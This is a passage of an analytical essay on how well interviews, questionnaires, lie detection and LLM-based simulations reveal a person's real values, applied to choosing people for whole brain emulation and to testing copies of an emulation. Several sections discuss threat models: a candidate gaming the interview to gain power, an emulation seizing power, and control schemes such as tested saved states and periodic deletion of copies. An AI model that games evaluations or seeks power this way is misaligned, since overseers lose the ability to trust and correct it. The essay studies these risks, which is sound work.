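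Suppose instead that Simon thinks the stranger's child should get the place, all things considered, but freely gives it to his friend's child. The philosopher Donald Davidson asked in 1970 how this is possible, since it seems that people want more to do what they judge better, and do what they want more if they are free to. He answered that "all things considered, the fair choice is better" is a judgment relative to a set of reasons. People act on an unconditional conclusion, and this judgment doesn't logically force Simon to conclude unconditionally that the fair choice is better. He can therefore hold, irrationally but without contradicting himself, that the reasons favor fairness while concluding that he will help his friend. Davidson later suggested that such cases make most sense if the mind contains subsystems that work partly on their own, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to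 Weakness of Will*.

Richard Holton uses "weakness of will" to mean giving up a resolution too easily, rather than acting against one's judgment. If Simon resolves in June to draw lots for the vacancies and drops the plan in August when a friend calls, he is weak-willed in Holton's sense. If he never made a resolution, he only acts against his judgment. This difference would matter to interviewers because a candidate who knows her temptations can protect herself against them if she reliably keeps her resolutions, although she might keep a bad resolution just as reliably.

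Both accounts explain how Simon can sincerely believe in equality and still act against it, so his sincerity is a poor guide to what his copy would do.

### A pattern with no simple answer

Eric Schwitzgebel, who also studied the ethics professors, doubts that we have to choose between Simon's principle and his conduct. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) argues that to value something is mainly to live in a certain way. Someone who values her marriage is disposed to say so, but she also makes time to work through tensions, becomes alarmed if her spouse seems to grow distant, and doesn't seriously consider an affair. She can fit this pattern to a greater or lesser degree, just as a person can be more or less extraverted.

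One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely says that people of all races are equally beautiful. But at the beach, her spontaneous admiration goes mostly to white people. Schwitzgebel says she "kind of" finds all races equally beautiful, and he thinks that once we have described how she speaks, feels and acts in various situations, there is no further fact to discover. By the same reasoning, Simon kind of values equality.

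Schwitzgebel rejects the idea that the attitudes we endorse are our real ones, because it lets people keep a flattering picture of themselves whatever they do. He writes that "the flesh is the spirit, in large part." But his view leaves some room for excuses, since people show their dispositions only under normal conditions. A fair person is still fair when asleep or delirious. Simon might plead that vacancies always come up in the August rush, when he is tired. Interviewers should be careful with such excuses, because being alone and overworked might be normal for his emulation.

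Jahn and Beck call views like Schwitzgebel's *surface accounts* of valuing. They contrast these with *layer accounts*, on which to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable, and the dispositions are only effects of that state. Their main example is Barak, who becomes so depressed that he stops doing nearly everything a devoted partner does, but still sincerely says that he values his partnership. A surface account implies that he no longer values it, which many people would find harsh, whereas a layer account allows that he still does.

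Layer accounts may also explain more. Perhaps Simon's mind contains one representation that he uses when he argues about policy and another that guides him when he looks at the waiting list by himself. Schwitzgebel describes such a split but doesn't explain it. The layer explanation is useful only if the mind contains both representations.

Jahn and Beck don't say which kind of account is right, and suggest that the choice depends partly on what we want to use the concept of valuing for. People choosing a candidate mostly want to predict conduct, so they need the whole pattern. But they also need to predict conduct in situations no human has faced, and a correct explanation of the pattern would help with that more than a longer description would.

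### Seeing a good person underneath

Observers who say what Simon is like "deep down" may partly be describing their own values. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behavior they consider morally good than in behavior they consider bad, and that their own moral values influence what they take the true self to be.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) replicated the basic finding that people see more of the true self in changes for the better than in changes for the worse. The average ratings, given in their *Reply to decision letter #372*, were 68.4 for good changes and 54.9 for bad ones, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The effect was smaller than in the original study. It explained 20 percent of the relevant variation in people's forced choices, down from 39 percent, according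 to FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*. People also saw more of the true self in bad changes than in morally neutral ones, so they don't simply dismiss bad behavior as unlike the person.

The same tendency may affect judgments about the gap itself. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) link the tendency to earlier findings that moral judgments influence what people think someone values and whether they see weakness of will. Two interviewers could therefore agree on every fact about the vacancies and still disagree about what Simon values. One who cares most about equality might say that he really values equality and gives in to temptation, while one who cares most about loyalty might say that he is a good friend who has picked up some abstract ideas about fairness.

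These studies give interviewers a reason to distrust the feeling that a candidate is good underneath, especially when the interviewers share the principles she professes. The studies don't prove that nobody has a true self, or that the true self isn't good.

### What the copy would inherit

A faithful emulation of Simon would have his belief in equality, his pleasure in doing favors, his talent for finding reasons and his occasional shame, because a brain scan would not separate the real Simon from the rest. It would refuse a bribe from a donor, but it would give too many places to its friends whenever it decided alone. This is true on every one of the philosophical accounts, because they differ in what they call Simon's values, not in what they imply a copy of him would do.

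The copy might have different friends, though, such as its operators, the other emulations it works with, or further copies of Simon. A preference that led to a few children getting a summer of free music lessons could then determine who gets money, computing power or protection.

The philosophical accounts matter more if someone proposes to edit the copy. Making Simon less partial could look like helping him if his real values are the desires he endorses, but it would replace some of his values if they are the whole pattern. It could also unintentionally make him less kind to other people, since the affection behind his favoritism may be part of what makes him kind to them.

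All this assumes an accurate copy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) points out that the rules by which neurons change over hours and days are poorly understood, and that drugs, hormones, sleep and small genetic differences all affect memory and learning. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might think coherently but drift from the original, much as a person can change after taking a drug for years. The gap between its professed values and its behavior would then differ somewhat from Simon's, and his record would be a worse guide to it.

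### The argument that emulations are a known quantity

Some researchers see copying a human as safer than designing an AI, because we already know what humans are like. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon calls emulations a "relatively known quantity" compared with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. She argues that a very intelligent system will rearrange the world to suit its goals, and that most rearrangements on that scale would kill us. Possible minds could have an enormous range of goals, she says, while emulations "have our values." In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon adds that what we already know about human psychology could help people choose whom to emulate and design institutions for emulations in advance.

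If the argument is supposed to justify trusting a particular candidate, it needs three premises:

1. The copy keeps the original's values.
2. People can find out what those values are before they make the copy.
3. Those values will govern the copy's choices.

Each premise sounds reasonable on its own, but "values" has to mean the same thing in all three. The accounts above give different results, even if the copy is perfect:

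| What "values" means | Does the copy start with them? | Can people know them beforehand? | Do they govern its choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated principles | Yes | Easily | Only sometimes |
| Desires the person endorses | Yes | Partly, since people misjudge themselves | Not when the person's will is weak |
| Preferences shown by past choices | Yes | Where a record exists | In similar situations |
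| The whole pattern of dispositions | Yes | Only in part | Yes, almost by definition |

The argument seems strongest when people switch from one meaning of "values" to another. They learn a candidate's principles by asking her, then assume they know the dispositions that will govern her copy.

Different parts of the gap between professed values and behavior threaten different premises behind choosing a person to emulate. Lies, self-deception and poor self-forecasts threaten the premise that people can know a candidate's values before emulating her. Weakness of will threatens the premise that her values will govern her copy's choices, if "values" means her considered judgments. So does moral wiggle room, since a principle can't guide a choice if she avoids learning that it applies. The premise that the copy will keep her values is safest on the first day, but copying errors, a long life and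 the effects of power threaten it.

The best reply is that Salamon was making a comparison, so nobody has to know a candidate perfectly. Simon is unfair to strangers' children, but he wants them to live and would be horrified if they were harmed, whereas an AI might not care about them at all. People also have long experience with failings like his and know some remedies, such as having two people sign off on each vacancy. It would be odd to reject him for a fault nearly everyone shares while trusting a mind with goals no human has ever had.

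This reply supports the modest conclusion that an accurate emulation would probably begin with values somewhere in the human range, which is wide. Salamon herself showed a picture of marching soldiers while remarking that having our values has its downsides. She also warned that competition between emulations could erode their values, and that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. The abstract of *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (Shulman, 2012) says it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane. Copying a brain does not guarantee those traits.

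The comparison with AI may also have become less favorable to emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that developers can see more of what happens inside language models than inside a brain, and will have put far more effort into designing and testing the models. It adds that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an emulation's. But better tools for inspecting an AI don't make its goals humane, so these arguments weaken the case for emulations without settling it.

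### What people would want on reflection

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal to aim an AI at what a wiser humanity would want, rather than at anyone's present values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted the AI to account for people's wish to be better by asking what they would want if they "were more the people we wished we were." He offered CEV as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could later replace.

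Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, which is in box B, so someone who hands him box A isn't really helping him. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and has made up the justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's *volition*, meaning what he would want after this kind of correction.

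Simon's reasons for choosing his friends' children resemble Fred's justification. If Simon would be ashamed of his favoritism once he saw the figures and understood his motives, the extrapolation would drop it. But after long thought, he might instead decide that his strict egalitarianism was too simple and that people may do some favors for their friends. Either way, the extrapolated Simon's behavior would match the values he professed.

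Like Frankfurt's view, CEV gives weight to the person someone wishes to be, but it also depends on what they would wish after learning and thinking more. Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value*, similarly defines values as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. It is hard to decide which conditions are ideal. In Yudkowsky's terms, Simon's volition has *spread* if he would reach different conclusions depending on which books he read first, and it is *muddled* if he would regret both favoring his friend and not favoring him.

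An emulation of Simon alone would keep all of his partiality toward his friends. Extrapolating the wishes of all humanity would largely cancel that partiality out, because other people favor their own friends, while the wish that everyone should have a fair chance would add up across people. Yudkowsky makes this point about groups that hate each other, arguing that their hatreds conflict while the wishes of people who love everyone reinforce one another.

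Yudkowsky also considered relying on unusually wise and kind people. He objected that somebody would have to define wisdom and kindness, and that programmers who built their own definition into the search would be taking over the world by proxy. He added that if our best people weren't good enough, we would have to extrapolate them too, and then we might as well extrapolate everyone. Supporters of copying one person can answer that this assumes extrapolation works. If nobody knows how to compute what a wiser humanity would want, copying a decent person with known faults may be better.

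### Checking the result

The humanity whose wishes CEV would follow doesn't exist, so nobody can ask it whether the AI got those wishes right. People today could check the first steps of the extrapolation, but they become less able to check it as it improves on them. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation *short-distance* if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, so researchers could show Simon the vacancy figures and see whether he reacts as predicted. At *medium distance*, he would agree only after long education and argument. At *long distance*, his present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible.

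Yudkowsky discusses letting a *Last Judge*, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he thinks that even a good future is bound to contain something that would horrify us. Many Americans in 1800, including most abolitionists, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If a Last Judge were horrified, the cause might therefore be a mistake in the extrapolation or the judge's own limitations. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a judge would be necessary, and says he would not trust any design until he saw that it worked.

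Yudkowsky was also not certain that extrapolation would bring out the best in human nature, though he hoped it would. He considered the possibility that only a fifth of humanity would turn out to care about niceness, and that the rest would vote to let people torture the minds they create. People tend to see a good true self in others, so his hope deserves some suspicion, but this tendency doesn't show that he was wrong. He thought that if humanity wanted nothing coherent, the system should stop safely instead of forcing an answer.

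Simon, by contrast, is a real person, so interviewers can question him, talk to parents whose children missed out, and count the late vacancies. They can check his claim that he treats all children alike against the waiting list, but they have no such record for an imagined wiser humanity. Where Simon's behavior left no record, his sincere answers may mislead them. Even if they learned everything about him, they would only have an accurate description of a man who favors his friends, while a successful extrapolation could correct that fault.

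An emulation might offer a way to combine the two. A copy of Simon could study and reflect for decades, and then interviewers could question the person he had become. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls long reflection the hardest use of an emulation to get right, because it is difficult to copy someone accurately enough for such a long period and to confirm that the copying worked. The older Simon might give a much better account of fairness than the original did, but interviewers would still need to find out how he fills a vacancy when he is alone.

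## What interviews and questionnaires can reveal

Few candidates leave a record like Simon's waiting list, which shows what he does when he decides alone, so interviewers would have to learn much of what they want to know by asking. Suppose they ask Ruth, the accountant who padded her bus fare, whether she would be honest if nobody could check. They will get the right idea of her only if she knows what she would do, she tells them, and they judge her answer correctly.

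Errors at these steps multiply. Imagine that, across many candidates, people's beliefs about their own honesty correlate at 0.6 with how they later behave. What they say correlates at 0.7 with what they believe, and the interviewers' ratings correlate at 0.7 with what they say. If the errors at each step are unrelated, the ratings correlate with behavior at

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.29.

These inputs are illustrative, but the result is close to what real selection methods achieve. A perfect lie detector would raise it to 0.42. Adding perfect interviewers would raise it to 0.6 but no higher, because candidates would still be wrong about themselves. To get past that limit, interviewers need information that doesn't come from the candidate, such as old expense forms.

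### What candidates know about themselves

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passersby in a store judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

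In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version mostly found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating. They said these things had made them dislike him, although their dislike had made his accent and looks seem irritating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behavior don't observe its causes. They pick a cause that sounds plausible, and they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

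Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that other causes may have mattered more. Their claim is also narrower than it is often taken to be. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* quotes their view that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. So Ruth may know that she plans to enter 3 dollars without knowing what will make her enter 45.

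People can also describe what influenced their choices much more accurately than the shoppers did. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a study of movies. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices judged how much each feature had mattered less accurately than the participant did, which suggests that participants weren't just drawing conclusions from their own behavior. Participants were much less accurate about the shortcuts they had used to decide.

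This is good evidence that people can know their own priorities, but Morris and colleagues gave them an easy task. Wanting a good kitchen is nothing to be ashamed of, and the participants had a list of all nine features in front of them. A list of Simon's criteria for filling vacancies would probably include how keen a child is and how long the family has waited, but not friendship with Simon, unless somebody already suspected him of favoring his friends.

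Moral opinions can be easy to reverse. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements on a clipboard. A hidden paper slip then changed two of the statements to their opposites, so someone who had condemned government surveillance of email now appeared to support it. The researchers asked participants to read out these answers and explain them. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued fluently for the view they had just rejected.

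Some of them may have trusted the form more than their memory. People with stronger feelings about a particular statement were more likely to notice the change, but they missed 31 percent of the reversals even where they had chosen the most extreme rating. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general noticed no more often than anyone else. *People confabulate with high confidence* offers a way to reconcile such results with those of Morris and colleagues, which is that people make up reasons when they had little basis for the original decision. If so, a candidate's eloquent defense of a principle is weak evidence that she holds it. Interviewers would learn more by asking about it again some weeks later, in different words.

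A candidate who answers frankly could still be wrong about themselves. Wilson and Dunn argue in *Self-Knowledge* that people fail to know themselves more often because they have no conscious access to much of their mind than because they push unwelcome thoughts away.

### What candidates choose to say

Candidates who know the truth about themselves may still misrepresent it. In 2007, Julia Levashina and Michael Campion reported that more than 90 percent of undergraduate job candidates had faked in interviews in some way, and that between 28 and 75 percent had done something closer to outright lying. In 2006, Scott Birkeland and colleagues combined studies of personality questionnaires and found that job applicants rated themselves about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than people with no job at stake did.

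Exaggeration harms the ranking only if some candidates exaggerate more than others. If candidates differ as much in exaggeration as in how honest they believe themselves to be, and the two are unrelated, the correlation between their answers and their beliefs is 1/√2, or about 0.71. It would be lower if the less honest candidates exaggerated more, which seems likely.

Interviews can even put candid people at a disadvantage. If Ruth says that she once padded a claim, and a rival who has padded dozens says he never has, a panel that believes them both will choose the rival. Some questionnaires include statements that are almost too good to be true, such as "I have never told a lie," to catch people like him. But an unusually good person would also agree with more of these statements than most people would, so a high score could mean that someone is either unusually good or lying.

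The Honesty-Humility studies found that some people admit their dishonesty in anonymous research, but even when answers are anonymous, questionnaires predict conduct only modestly. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies comparing personality traits with cooperative or generous behavior in economic games. Across eight broad traits and 43 narrow ones, the average correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. A candidate for emulation might also have months to work out what the panel wanted to hear.

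### Catching a lie

Interviewers may struggle to tell when a candidate is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special training or equipment. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would usually have given 50 percent. They correctly identified 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies.

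Most lie-detection experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's results taking this into account. The proportion of lies strongly affects how often an interviewer's suspicions are right. If a candidate lies in 10 of 100 answers, an average judge will catch about five of the lies but also mistake about 35 of the 90 true answers for lies, so about seven in eight of the answers the judge suspects will be true.

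Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies much. Across 108 studies, police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists did no better than students. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) attributes this mainly to how little liars' behavior reveals, and less to people watching for the wrong signs, such as shifty eyes. People also look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed, so an honest candidate who cares about being chosen may seem less honest than a relaxed liar.

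These experiments used short encounters between strangers. Interviewers who had months could do better, mainly by comparing Ruth's answers with expense forms, emails and other people's accounts. The extra time probably wouldn't make them better at reading her face.

Polygraph examiners look for signs of lying in heart rate and other bodily reactions rather than in the face. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) reviewed laboratory studies and found a typical accuracy index of 0.86, which means that a randomly chosen liar would have a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person 86 percent of the time. In most of these studies, people lied about a specific event such as a staged theft. The Council expected lower accuracy in screening, where the questions are vaguer and people may not know whether "no" is a truthful answer.

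The Council then showed why even a better machine would do badly at finding rare offenders. It imagined testing 10,000 government employees, of whom 10 are spies, with an accuracy index of 0.90. The examiners can decide how suspicious a chart must be before somebody fails:

| | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive setting | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
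| Strict setting | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the sensitive setting, only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With the strict setting, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly but passes eight of the ten spies. No other setting avoids this trade-off between failing innocent employees and passing spies. The same arithmetic applies to any test for a rare kind of person, including an interview.

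Rejecting 1,598 suitable people matters less to someone choosing whom to emulate than to the government, because thousands of others remain. But two of those would be spies, who might have trained for the test. The Council warned that people can alter the reactions a polygraph records, and that serious security threats have the strongest reasons to learn how. It did think polygraphs might deter some bad applicants and prompt confessions, because people believe they work.

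Even a perfectly accurate polygraph would pass a self-deceived candidate.

### Confident interviewers

Interviewers can misjudge someone even when nobody lies to them. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes a woman who thought she had arrived five minutes early for a job interview. The panel thought she was 25 minutes late and was impressed by how calm she was about it. They offered her the job without asking a question that could have revealed the misunderstanding.

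Dana and colleagues tested how easily interviewers make sense of what they hear. They had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grades for a semester. In one group, the interviewee secretly switched halfway through from truthful answers to a yes or no determined by the first letters of the question's last two words. The interviewers didn't notice, and they felt they had learned just as much as those who had received truthful answers.

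The interviews also made predictions worse. Interviewers knew each student's earlier grades, which alone correlated at 0.65 with the later grades they were trying to predict. Their predictions correlated at 0.61 with the actual grades for a student they hadn't met, but at 0.31 for the student they had interviewed. Dana and colleagues think that casual impressions diluted the useful information.

The evidence that interviews make predictions less accurate is weaker than the evidence that they create misplaced confidence. In Dana and colleagues' second experiment, people who watched recorded interviews predicted grades about as well with an interview as without one, and each experiment used only seven or eight sets of grades. But the viewers again felt they had learned as much from random answers as from real ones. When the researchers described the methods to 169 other students, 57 percent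 said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview. In a later study by Edgar Kausel and his collaborators, described in Scientific American, hiring managers chose between real airline employees using test scores, and those who also saw interview scores were more overconfident.

A few months with Ruth would give her interviewers many more impressions than 20 minutes would. They would certainly feel that they knew her.

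### What the common methods predict

In a *structured interview*, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers by rules set beforehand. This makes it harder for interviewers to base their judgment on one charming remark. Structured interviews also give better results. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average validity of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Older estimates of 0.51 and 0.38 were too high, partly because researchers had assumed that the employees they studied varied much less than applicants do, and had raised the correlations to compensate. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that this correction was often much too large.

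These figures describe how well interviews predict job performance, which isn't the same as honesty. A skillful embezzler can get excellent performance reviews. *Integrity tests* come closer to the purpose. Some ask openly about theft and other misconduct, while others measure traits such as dependability. Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt combined 665 results in 1993 and reported high validities. In 2012 Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues analyzed 104 studies that met stricter standards, and they got much lower ones:

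| Method and source | What it predicts | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (Sackett and colleagues) | Job performance | 0.42 |
| Unstructured interview (Sackett and colleagues) | Job performance | 0.19 |
| Integrity test (Ones and colleagues) | Supervisors' ratings of job performance | 0.41 |
| Integrity test (Van Iddekinge and colleagues) | Job performance | 0.15 |
| Integrity test (Van Iddekinge and colleagues) | Misconduct at work that employees report themselves | 0.42 |
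| Integrity test (Van Iddekinge and colleagues) | Misconduct at work in employers' records | 0.15 |

Much of the older evidence came from companies that sell integrity tests. In Van Iddekinge's data, the validity for job performance was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others. Ones and her colleagues replied that Van Iddekinge's analysis had left out relevant studies. Sackett and colleagues later estimated the validity at 0.31, but it varies so much that they expect it to be below 0.05 in about a tenth of settings.

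The two validity figures for misconduct matter most here: 0.42 against self-reports and 0.15 against employers' records. A person who admits to stealing on an integrity test will probably admit it on the next questionnaire too, so 0.42 partly measures how consistently people confess. Employers' records miss thefts that nobody discovered, so 0.15 is probably too low. The true validity is probably between the two, and 0.3 is a reasonable guess.

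Interviewers can also ask people who know the candidate. In 2010 Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones combined ratings of 44,178 people by friends, relatives, coworkers and strangers. These ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance considerably better than self-ratings did. Raters who were close to the person were generally more accurate, but closeness helped very little with traits that carry strong moral approval or disapproval, such as agreeableness. People may be reluctant to see or report a friend's moral faults.

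That is a good reason for interviewers to choose the informants themselves, and to include former subordinates and people who lost a dispute with the candidate. Ruth's colleagues could describe how she treats trainees and whether she admits mistakes, but none of them saw her fill in her form at midnight.

Combining methods helps. Sackett and colleagues calculated an average validity of 0.47 across all the combinations of five common methods, again for job performance. They also found that the best methods tend to sample the work, for example by having applicants do part of the job or describe what they did in a similar situation. Sampling the work is harder when the job is being an emulation with great power.

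### Simulating a person from an interview

Interviews may contain more information than human interviewers use, and researchers can test this with language models. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer new questions as that person would. The November 2026 version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5.

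For attitudes this works fairly well. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, the simulations matched 69.4 percent of people's answers. Simulations that knew only facts such as age, race and political views matched 60.4 percent, about the same as always choosing the most common answer. Adding people's answers to other survey questions raised the figure to 72.8 percent. When people answered the same questions two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 79.5 percent of the time, which limits how accurate the simulations can be.

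Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money, in which they could share, trust or cooperate. Here the interviews didn't help. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, so if the choice is how to divide a dollar, an error of 0.28 means missing by 28 cents:

| Prediction based on | Average error in the games |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 0.27 |
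| Two-hour interview | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The average choice of all participants | 0.28 |
| The same person's choices two weeks apart | 0.21 |

After two hours of conversation, the model could predict someone's views on religion or politics much better than a stranger could. But it predicted how that person would treat others in games with money at stake no better than if it had assumed everyone was average. Seeing the person play those games once was more informative than anything the person had said.

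Part of the failure came from the model, whose simulated people chose too much like profit maximizers. But Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on how other participants had played. It predicted the same answer for nearly everyone, and its error was 0.24 with interviews and surveys and 0.25 with demographic facts alone. They suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values turn into behavior when money or reputation is involved. A better model might still find clues in the transcripts that these models missed.

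Other researchers have had less success even with attitudes. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The twins' answers were 74.8 percent accurate, compared with 74.6 percent for twins built only from demographic facts and 62.9 percent for random answers. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20.

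Peng and colleagues objected that Park's group had calculated correlations differently, by comparing one person's answers to many questions with the answers from that person's simulation. Such a correlation can be high even if the simulation uses no information about the individual. Nearly everyone cares more about their children than about parking rules, so a simulation of the average citizen would match both Ruth and Simon on that, but it could not show which of them was more honest. Someone choosing between candidates needs the kind of correlation that Peng and colleagues report, because it measures differences between people.

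The latest results from Park and colleagues do show that simulations can capture something specific to individuals. Their fullest simulations agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 percent of the time. The difference from Peng's results may come from better models, the interviews or the questions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) also argues that richer descriptions fail to make simulations faithful to individuals, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no set of inputs captures a whole person. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), a twin that behaves realistically may still be unable to stand in for the person, so researchers have to check it separately for each thing they want to measure.

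### Choosing the best of 100

Now suppose that a panel interviews 100 candidates and picks the one with the highest score for honesty. Assume that the score has a validity of 0.3 for how honestly people behave on average over many situations, and that both follow bell curves. The highest of 100 scores will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected honesty is

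0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75

standard deviations above average. This is a real improvement over picking someone at random, since about 77 percent of people fall below that level. But it is only an expectation. The true honesty of such winners still varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.96, so the average person's level lies only 0.78 of those standard deviations below what we expect of the winner. A bell curve puts 22 percent of cases below that point. After interviewing 100 people, the panel would have roughly a one in five chance of choosing someone less honest than average.

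Better methods would help, as the same calculation shows:

| Validity | Winner's expected honesty, in standard deviations above average | Chance that the winner is below average | Chance that the winner is in the most honest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.48 | 31% | 21% |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 22% | 29% |
| 0.42 | 1.05 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 4% | 60% |

Interviewing more people has limited benefit. If interview scores had a validity of 0.3, the expected honesty of the top scorer among 10,000 candidates would be 1.16 standard deviations above average, and there would still be an 11 percent chance that this person was less honest than average.

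With a validity of 0.3, honesty accounts for 9 percent of the differences between scores. Luck, charm, practice and a talent for guessing what the panel wants could all be part of the other 91 percent. If we combine these other influences into one measure, we can expect the winner to be about 2.4 standard deviations above average on it (0.95 × 2.5). So although the panel was looking for exceptional honesty, it mostly selected for being good at its interview.

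### Rare betrayals

The panel would care less about average honesty than about whether the emulation would ever do something disastrous, such as seizing power. In Hartshorne and May's data, the highest possible correlation between a predictor and a single act was about 0.48. If the same limit applied here, a measure that correlated 0.3 with average honesty would correlate about 0.14 with a single decision.

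The rarity of the worst people adds to the difficulty, but even a weak test is quite good at avoiding them if they score badly. Suppose one person in 100 would betray everyone's trust if given great power, and these people are the least honest 1 percent on the trait the interview measures. Picking the top scorer out of 100 would then cut the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,400.

But the people most likely to betray a panel's trust may score well. Someone who wants the power for herself has a strong reason to study the interview, rehearse her answers and behave impeccably until the scan. Suppose one of the 100 candidates is such a person, and she typically scores one standard deviation higher than the others. She then has about an 8 percent chance of being chosen, compared with 1 percent if the panel drew lots. In that case, using the interview would be worse than drawing lots, and the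 panel would have no way of noticing.

Interviewers would need evidence to know which of these cases they were in. Psychologists can measure how well a test predicts petty theft because petty theft is common. If only one person in 100 would commit a particular betrayal, a test that correlates 0.3 with the underlying trait would correlate only about 0.08 with the act, because nearly everyone in the data does the same thing. To have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small, researchers would have to interview about 1,200 people, give them all great power, and record which of them abused it, probably about 12.

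## Testing copies of an emulation

With an emulation, researchers could put copies of one person into an invented world, offer each copy a chance to abuse its power, and count how many take it. This would approximate giving 1,200 people great power to see who abuses it, which nobody could do.

### Running the same evening twice

At any moment, an emulation is a set of numbers describing the state of its simulated neurons and synapses. Its operators can save those numbers and later start one copy from them, or a thousand. Each new copy remembers nothing of the tests run on earlier copies, whereas a living candidate grows warier with every trick interviewers play on her.

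Suppose researchers have emulated Ruth, the accountant who padded her bus fare. They save the emulation late at night after a virtual conference, start 200 copies and give each one an expense form. A hundred copies first read that the rent is overdue, and the others read that it has been paid. If 60 copies in the first group and 20 in the second pad the form, worry about money almost certainly made the difference, because all 200 were identical until they read the message. Testing copies could show what would have changed one particular person's behavior, which most psychology experiments on the gap can't do. It would also show how often Ruth pads the form on such an evening.

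### A tested state and an hourly reset

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed using saved states to produce emulations whose motives others could trust. Copies from one saved state start with the same loyalties, so testers can learn about all of them by examining some through psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Because copies would normally diverge as they had different experiences, they would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the tested state.

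One saved state could staff an entire army or civil service this way. Shulman notes that such a workforce could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny. If the testers had misjudged the saved state, every officer would share the flaw, so colleagues who might otherwise have stopped a traitor would be tempted too. Shulman's scheme for enforcing treaties suggests a partial remedy. Rival groups would form joint teams of copies of different people, and each member could raise the alarm independently.

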